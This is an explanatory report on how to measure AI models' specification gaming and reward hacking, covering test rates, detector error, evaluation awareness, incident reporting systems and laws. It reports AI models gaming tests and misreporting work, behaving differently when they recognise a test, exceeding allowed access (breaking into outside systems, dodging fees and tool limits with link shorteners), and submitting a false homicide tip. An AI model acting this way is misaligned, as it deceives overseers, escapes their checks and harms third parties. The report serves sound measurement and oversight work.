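| Gray Swan | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 25 scenarios | 62.8% |

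Rates from different rows of the table are comparable only if they come from the same test. o3's 30.4% and GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% come from different tasks and use different definitions, so the lower figure is not evidence that gaming has become rarer. Rankings can also change between tests. METR found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated, according to Forkast, but in AISI's tests GPT-5.4's rate was higher than Sol's.

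A single study can produce several rates. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 1,518 runs by 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. With no instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the time but solved 26.1% of the tasks honestly, so cheated passes were about 15% of all runs and 37% of passes. Earlier audits of similar tasks had found cheating in 0.3% of logs, which should be compared with the 15%, and in 3.4% of successful runs, which should be compared with the 37%, although the audits covered different models.

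### Gaming in ordinary-looking work

Most of these tests involve code or hacking. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) describes eight settings, five of them without coding, built to study gaming in tasks like those models do after release. In one, a sales agent can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In another, a model has to complete several written tasks, but one file is empty, and a loose automatic check accepts any answer in the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the checking code, then made up a summary of an article that did not exist.

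Every frontier model they tested gamed at least some of the time in most of the settings. They also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning, which rewards correct answers, and found that this training raised the gaming rate by between 32% and 170%. These are relative increases, so a 170% rise would take a gaming rate from 10% to 27%. Some of the rise may reflect greater skill, since the earlier models sometimes made too little progress to reach the loophole.

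Two of the settings measure behavior that a single case can't show. In one, a customer-service model has to send each customer a link for rating the conversation. Leaving out the link more often for rude customers than for friendly ones suggests that the model is protecting its rating. The researchers subtract the omission rate for friendly customers from the rate for rude customers and count a negative result as zero.

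Replacing negative differences with zero slightly inflates low rates. Suppose a model omits the link 10% of the time for both kinds of customer, and the researchers run each version 100 times. Chance will usually make one measured rate a little higher than the other. Because the positive differences are kept and the negative ones become zero, the average gaming rate comes out at about 1.7%, even though the model treats both kinds of customer alike.

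### When no run shows gaming

Suppose testers inspect 300 runs and find no gaming. If the true rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

**(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.99%**

If a set of runs contains no gaming, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives a quick approximation of the upper bound on the gaming rate. Zero events in 300 runs gives an upper bound of about 1%, and zero in 3,000 gives about 0.1%. A company that sells 10 million runs a month could still have 100,000 gaming events a month even if a test of 300 runs found none.

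The runs are often not independent. If the 300 runs are 30 tasks repeated ten times each, and the model always does the same thing on a given task, the testers have only 30 separate observations and the upper bound is 9.5%. Models vary from run to run, so the effective sample size is usually between 30 and 300. With ten runs per task and a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same task, the standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5, or 5.5. That leaves about 55 effective runs and an upper bound of about 5%.

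Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues ran an identical prompt 100 times for each result in the sales setting. This measures behaviour on that prompt fairly precisely but gives little information about other sales tasks. Gray Swan's estimates are also quite uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 both scored 4.1%, and the 95% interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, about as wide as 140 independent runs would give. Small differences near the top of the ranking could be due to chance, but the gap between 4.1% and 62.8% is too large for that.

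Agents that work together are even less independent. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with 20,111 agents, some in networks of 256. In the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Labelling a cheat as rejected did not stop most agents from copying it. If no agent cheats in one network of 256, that might only mean that none happened to start, and the next network could have dozens of cases. Testers would need many separate networks to estimate how often cheating starts to spread.

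### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

Nobody can read millions of logs, so testers usually use a language model to flag suspicious ones. The model's accuracy has two measures. Sensitivity is the share of gaming runs that it flags, and specificity is the share of honest runs that it does not flag.

Suppose a detector has 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity, and flags 2.5% of runs. The flagged runs include 80% of the gaming runs and 1% of the honest ones:

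**0.025 = 0.80 × p + 0.01 × (1 − p), so p = (0.025 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01) = 1.9%**

In 10,000 runs, about 190 would involve gaming. The detector would flag 152 of them along with 98 honest runs, so about two in five flags would be false.

When gaming is rare, the estimated gaming rate depends heavily on the detector's specificity, which is hard to measure precisely enough. Suppose the 99% specificity comes from 5 false alarms in 500 honest runs. The 95% interval for the false-alarm rate is then about 0.3% to 2.3%. With those two values, the formula gives gaming rates from under 0.3% to over 2.7%. Checking a few thousand honest runs would narrow this range more than improving the detector's sensitivity.

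AISI refined its monitor to reduce false alarms and estimated how many cases it missed by testing it on examples people had found by hand. AISI calls the published rates lower bounds, which is correct if the monitor raised fewer false alarms than it missed cases. That seems likely for GPT-5.4's 14.1%, since a 1% false-alarm rate could account for only a small part of it, but the same false-alarm rate could produce all of a 0.8% result.

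Human reviewers make mistakes too. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes skimming some runs that a grader had marked as cheating and at first concluding that the grader was wrong, until a closer look showed that Fable 5.2 had misdescribed the numbers in its own code. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three detectors with human review on programming tasks and found that a language-model judge did very well in clear cases, while hidden extra tests added little. Asking the model cannot replace review either, since the models in AISI's tests described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

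Testers can avoid much of this by planting a loophole whose use leaves a definite trace, such as a file of answers that an honest agent has no reason to open. A simple program can then check every run, though only for that loophole.

### From a test to everyday use

Testers often choose tasks that tempt a model to cheat, because they can't study gaming in a test where it is impossible. An extreme example is the chess experiment with Stockfish. Ward (2026), in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, cites the latest version of the paper on this experiment, in which o3 hacked the game in 88% of runs and never won fairly. This is useful to know about o3, but few users give it a task it can complete only by cheating.

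To estimate a rate in everyday use, an analyst can weight the rate for each kind of task by how often people set it:

**rate in use = Σ (share of use × gaming rate for that kind of task)**

Suppose a model games its objective in 20% of runs on tasks with a loophole and in 1% of runs on other tasks. A test with equal numbers of runs on each kind of task would give a rate of 10.5%. If tasks with a loophole make up only 5% of actual use, the rate in use is 0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 1%, or 1.95%.

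Reweighting can also reverse a comparison, as it does here for two invented models:

| | Exploitable tasks | Other tasks | Even test mix | 5% exploitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 20% | 1% | 10.5% | 1.95% |
| Model Q | 10% | 2% | 6.0% | 2.4% |

Q looks better in the test, but P would game less often in use. Nearly half of P's gaming in use would happen in the "other" tasks, even though its rate there is only 1%. A test that concentrates on tempting scenarios would measure that 1% poorly or not at all.

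Gray Swan's tracker has the same limitation because it weights its 25 scenarios equally. Its average would equal the rate in actual use only by coincidence, and reweighting it would require knowing how often customers' tasks resemble each scenario.

A developer with access to real traffic can count gaming directly, without using the weights. OpenAI uses a monitor to check tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents. According to AiNews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*, the most common problems, which include getting around restrictions and deception, each affect less than 1% of traffic. These categories only partly overlap with gaming. Even a rate of 0.5% would mean 50,000 affected runs in every ten million.

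The monitor also found every incident that employees had reported, along with others that they had missed, so active surveillance did better than spontaneous reports in a direct comparison. This does not establish the monitor's sensitivity, because the incidents that people notice and report are probably the easiest to detect.

A model has no traffic to count before its release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a method in which researchers take the opening turns of past conversations and have the new model write the next reply. They forecast the number of bad replies per 100,000 turns and later compare the forecast with the real rate. Using past conversations keeps the tasks in roughly their natural proportions. Agents are harder to simulate because the simulation must also imitate the response of each tool they use. OpenAI tracked 20 categories of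 behaviour this way, using only conversations from people who let the company use their data. If those people set different kinds of task from other users, the forecast will be inaccurate for the other users.

### Models that recognise a test

Reweighting assumes that a model behaves the same way on a given task in a test and in real use. peralice added one line to a task designed to tempt models to cheat, telling them the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%.

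If a model behaved like this whenever it suspected a test, and it always suspected one in its testers' scenarios, the measured rate would be about a fifth of the rate in use. The evidence for this is thin so far: the experiment used one environment, peralice calls the work very tentative, and telling a model it is being tested may affect it differently from letting it work this out.

Anthropic's own audits suggest that evaluation awareness is a growing problem. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the company's finding that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. cheema objects that the company does not say whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can correct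 a measured rate for the effect of evaluation awareness.

Searching a model's written reasoning for remarks about tests gives only a minimum count of the runs in which the model was thinking about tests. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found very few such remarks, but most of the companies let them see only summaries of the reasoning or none of it. Replaying real conversations probably helps, since people wrote those prompts to get something done rather than to test a model.

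### Finding what to count

A count covers only the behaviour someone thought to look for. The FDA could compare bleeding rates because bleeding was a known risk of dabigatran and had its own billing codes. A search for bleeding would not have found a new kind of rash, however many patients it covered.

One of AISI's cybersecurity tasks was impossible because of a configuration mistake. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's own systems, and set off a security alert. AISI's staff learned of this trick from that single case. A checklist of known tricks, such as searching the web for a published solution, would probably not have included it.

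Individual cases can show testers new behaviours to look for, which is the best argument for continuing to collect them even when testers can measure rates. For example, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026, came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Prescription-event monitoring could also pick up unexpected problems to some extent, because its forms covered everything that had happened to the patient. A broad definition of cheating similarly helps an AI monitor catch unexpected behaviours, though reviewers then have to sort through more doubtful cases.

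Once someone has described a behaviour clearly, others can count it. For example, GPT-5.1 Thinking learned to use web search superficially, as if it were a calculator, which OpenAI named "calculator hacking". OpenAI found the behaviour at a similar rate in real use and when the model continued conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot transcripts. An outside group without access to OpenAI's logs could have run the same count on WildChat, but only after learning that the behaviour existed.

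## Designing a reporting system whose counts can be used

Many problems with existing case collections arise because nobody recorded details that were available at the time, such as the model version or how many other runs went well. Someone designing a new collection could ask for these details from the start.

### What a gaming report should record

Suppose a user of model B finds that it deleted a failing test instead of fixing the code. A useful report would have at least six fields:

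| Field | Example entry | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Model B, version 2, with the name of the agent program | Comparing models, because different versions end up in one row |
| Task and environment | Fix a login fault; the agent could edit the tests | Rerunning the case, and leaving out runs in which gaming was impossible |
| Dates of the event and the report | 3 June and 20 June | Separating new events from old ones that people report after publicity |
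| How someone noticed | The user compared the files by hand | Estimating the reporting fraction |
| Link to the log | Full transcript and a copy of the files | Verifying the case and finding duplicates |
| Number of comparable runs | 400 similar tasks that week, all checked | Calculating incidence |

Current databases have few fields for this information. Agarwal and Nene found that the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC had only six fields in common: an identifier, a title, a description, the date of the event, the developer and the deployer. They list no field in either database for a log or a number of runs.

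The version field matters because developers update models often. In the running example, model B has five reports from a million runs. Suppose its developer released version 2 partway through the period, and version 1 had two reports from 800,000 runs while version 2 had three from 200,000. The reporting rates are 2.5 and 15 per million, a sixfold difference that is not visible in the combined rate of five per million. With so few reports the difference could be chance, but without the version field nobody would know to investigate it.

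Recording how each case was found helps explain sudden clusters. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside companies during tests earlier in the year. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the company had searched its test records because OpenAI had disclosed a similar break-in the week before. A database that didn't record how cases were found would show three new reports in July without indicating that they came from a one-off search.

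The same field separates the cases that users noticed from those that a company found by scanning its logs. If the two sources were independent, an analyst could use capture-recapture to estimate the total number of cases from their overlap.

### Why reporters can't supply the run count alone

Even accurate run counts can give a badly wrong rate if they come only from people who saw gaming. Suppose 1,000 users each run an agent on 50 tasks, and it games its objective in 0.1% of runs. The 50,000 runs would produce about 50 gaming events, spread over about 49 users. Each of those users reports every event they saw and correctly states that they did 50 runs.

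An analyst who adds up the reports gets 50 events in about 2,440 runs, or 2%, which is 20 times the true rate. The other 951 users saw no gaming and sent no report, so their 47,560 runs are missing from the total.

Everyone therefore has to provide run totals, even those with no cases to report. The companies that operate agents are in the best position to do this. Each month, they could send a run total for each agent version and kind of task, along with the number of logs they inspected and the number of gaming cases they found, even if that number is zero. They would also need to agree on a unit of exposure.

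### Voluntary, mandatory and tiered reporting

*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) proposes a tiered reporting system for the United States. Reporting would at first be mandatory only for narrowly defined, severe events, such as safety-critical failures and security breaches. Reports of less serious harms would be voluntary. The duty to report would fall mainly on AI developers, who know most about how their systems fail, while users and companies that build on the models could report voluntarily.

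The proposal draws on 21 studies of American reporting systems and a comparison of 11 systems. In medicine, reporting duties grew out of disasters. More than 100 people died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, which its maker had sold without safety testing, and in 1938 Congress began to require evidence of safety before a drug went on sale. Drug companies have had to report adverse reactions since a 1962 law. The FDA's system for medical devices now has both a mandatory and a voluntary tier. Manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must report certain events, while individual doctors and patients may choose to.

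A law passed in 2000 required vehicle manufacturers to report information about defects, injuries and deaths. Developers of self-driving systems later had to send regulators crash data within a day. California's separate collision reports revealed trends that news coverage missed, which also supports the case for a duty to report.

Gailmard and colleagues warn that broad reporting criteria could overwhelm an agency with minor reports and make real threats harder to find. Model A, for example, games its objective 100,000 times in 10 million runs. If its developer had to report every case and an official spent ten minutes on each, reviewing them would take about 16,700 hours, or roughly a month of full-time work for 100 people.

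The FDA's Sentinel system, one precedent cited for starting small, is a weaker precedent than it looks. Sentinel began with a narrow set of events and expanded later, but it searches health records, so its early limits provide little evidence about how many reports people would send to an agency.

Gailmard and colleagues' other main concern is that developers have incentives not to report failures. A developer that admits to one may face lawsuits, closer scrutiny from regulators or bad publicity, or may lose ground to competitors. They suggest protecting companies from punishment if they report promptly and openly and haven't been wilfully negligent. Companies that take part could also receive pooled data from the rest of the industry.

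A legal duty to report can also discourage developers from looking for events. Suppose two developers each have 100 severe events. The first inspects all its logs and finds 90 of them. The second inspects a tenth of its logs and finds nine. If both report everything they found, the more careful developer appears to have ten times as many severe events. To correct for this, an analyst would need to know what share of its logs each developer inspected and how well its detector worked.

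| Design | Who reports | Main problem for counting |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Anyone who notices a case and chooses to report it | Nobody knows the reporting fraction |
| Mandatory for all gaming | Developers | Far too many cases to check, and a careful search produces more of them |
| Tiered | Developers for severe events, anyone for the rest | Companies may classify borderline cases as minor, and the voluntary tier still has an unknown reporting fraction |

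The tiered design is the best of the three for finding dangerous failures, but it would do little to show how common ordinary gaming is. Monthly totals from developers could provide that information without requiring 100,000 separate reports. Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge that regulators can't estimate probabilities from reports without usage figures, such as how often people deploy a model or give it a certain type of prompt.

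### Confidential reports in aviation

NASA runs the US Aviation Safety Reporting System with the aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Reporting is voluntary, and according to Gailmard and colleagues' comparison, the system protects reporters from civil liability and from FAA penalties such as suspension of a flying certificate. The public can read only anonymised reports, whereas the FDA publishes much of its drug-report data.

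Gailmard and colleagues credit the aviation reporting system's confidentiality with improving safety culture. Confidentiality probably also raises the fraction of incidents that get reported, since pilots have less to fear from describing their mistakes, but that fraction remains unknown.

Confidentiality would be harder to arrange for AI than for aviation. An aviation database can remove a pilot's name and keep the type of aircraft. When an AI developer reports on its own model, naming the model identifies the developer. Removing the model's name would protect the company but make it impossible to compare models or calculate reports per run. Confidential reporting would suit individual employees and users better, because a database could hide their names and still publish the model version.

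### AI failures in an existing system

Gailmard and colleagues would rather extend existing reporting systems than build a separate one for AI. Reports of AI failures in medical devices would go to the FDA, for example, and reports of failures in aircraft would go to the aviation system, with cross-references between agencies. This would spare companies from reporting twice, and each agency already has experts in its field.

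These systems classify events by the harm they cause, which makes gaming hard to count. Suppose developers train a program to detect tumours in scans, and it learns to recognise the scanner used for the sickest patients. It scores well in testing, then misses a tumour at a hospital that uses the same scanner for every patient. The hospital would probably report a missed diagnosis. Unless someone investigated the program, the report would look the same as one about a tumour missed because of a blurred image, and a search for gaming would not find it.

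Gailmard and colleagues point out that a duty to report works only if people can recognise a reportable event. A hospital can't be expected to diagnose a flaw in a program's training. The manufacturer might be able to, but only if the report includes the software version and the original scan.

### What the law requires

Mengesha and colleagues reviewed the laws that require reports of AI incidents, as they stood in May 2026:

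| Law | Who must report | What they must report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems | Serious incidents, to national authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents, to the EU's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | A handful of frontier AI developers | Catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and loss-of-control events |
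| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | A handful of frontier AI developers | Much the same events as in California |

They found no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific incident reports or even encouraged voluntary ones.

Ordinary gaming falls well below these thresholds. A coding agent that rewrites a failing test causes no catastrophe or security breach, and its user can still switch it off. The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader than the American ones, but Mengesha and colleagues say it leaves out many harms that most people would call serious. If an agent broke into another company's computers to finish its task, the break-in might qualify, but it would be recorded as a security breach, and the records still wouldn't count the runs in which agents took smaller shortcuts.

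These laws also do little to help outside analysts, because none of them requires regulators to publish the reports. Without the reports, an outsider can't remove duplicates, check the causes or match the cases to usage data. Duplicates could be a particular problem in the EU, where the two kinds of report go to different authorities that have no duty to combine them. If a high-risk system built on a general-purpose model failed, the system's provider might report the failure to a national authority while the model's provider reported it to the AI Office.

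Publishing only the annual total would not be much better, because it could rise just because one developer had started searching its old logs.

The thresholds make more sense for the laws' own purpose, which is to alert authorities to grave dangers. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that lawmakers should choose thresholds to suit their goals, and mention computing costs and numbers of users as possible measures. They also support adverse-event reporting for AI, but this isn't independent support, because Gailmard and two members of Gailmard's team worked on both papers. A threshold based on use would be more suitable for measuring how often gaming happens. For instance, any company whose agents did more than a million runs a month might have to publish its totals.

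The EU's monitoring rules are a possible starting point. Mengesha and colleagues note that providers of high-risk systems and providers of systemic-risk models have separate duties to monitor their products after release. The rules don't specify how providers should analyse the data, so regulators could ask for run totals and gaming counts in a standard format.

### Anthropic's disclosures

For now, much of the public information about failures inside AI companies comes from reports that the companies choose to publish. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which came out on 9 October, describes four kinds of behaviour by its Claude models:

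- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the cases it had found so far had minimal real-world impact. It withheld the organisations' names and some details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

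In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes how the model reached a page about an unsolved murder and submitted a made-up tip about seeing someone nearby. The model's instructions prohibited creating accounts and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. This arguably counts as gaming, because the model performed an example task as told but did something its designers presumably didn't want. Some of the other cases, such as avoiding a fee, may be plain rule-breaking, so an analyst could not count gaming cases by adding up all four categories.

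The model sent the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) gives 7 October as the date Anthropic told the police, though Anthropic's account gives 8 October. The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable". A database that recorded only the publication date would count this July event in October.

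A reporting deadline might not have helped much. Gailmard and colleagues describe a US cybersecurity law that will require companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours of becoming aware of them. Under a similar rule, Anthropic's deadline would have been 1 October, because the 72 hours would have started only when it found the tip.

The police could not have reported the case. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, so the department didn't know about it until Anthropic got in touch. A collection that relied on reports from the people affected would have missed this case.

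To calculate a rate from the false tip, an analyst would need to know how many pages with similar forms Haiku 4.5 had visited, how many of the logs Anthropic had searched, and whether the search would have detected a false tip.

Even when a company publishes a total, it may be the wrong one. In September 2026 Anthropic described its search for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents involving six runs. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, involving one run, in a set of transcripts that the scan had missed, from runs that also had internet access. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe.

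Six runs in 141,000 is about one in 23,500. Seven in 481 million is about one in 69 million, a rate almost 3,000 times lower. The second search included many tests that had nothing to do with hacking, so most of its transcripts offered little opportunity for a break-in. All the incidents happened in hacking tests that had internet access by mistake, so the most useful denominator would be the number of such tests, which neither total provides.

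*An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs of a hacking test. That is 21%, with a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 35% if the runs were independent. The rate applies only to that test, in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately allowed internet access and the model ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards.

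Even this figure may not represent hacking tests in general, because the public heard about these 43 runs only after something had gone wrong. If the institute had run nine other tests of the same size without any such actions, the overall rate would be 9 in 430, or about 2%. Testers could avoid this bias by publishing the results of every test, including those in which nothing went wrong.

Outsiders can ask a company for a count, but the company doesn't have to answer. In August 2026, Casar (2026), a member of the US House of Representatives, asked Anthropic how many times in the past year its internally deployed models had acted outside their authorised containers, the closed environments meant to confine them. Casar wrote in September that the company's reply had neither addressed this question nor included the logs he had requested. A week later, Anthropic said it was setting up a regular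 process for publishing what it learned about its models' behaviour, with clear criteria for what it would report and when.

Regular reports would make it easier to follow changes over time, but only if they included the number of runs. After finding the cases it disclosed in October, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Reports of Claude submitting forms on real websites during those evaluations should therefore fall sharply, even if Claude would be just as likely to do it with access restored.
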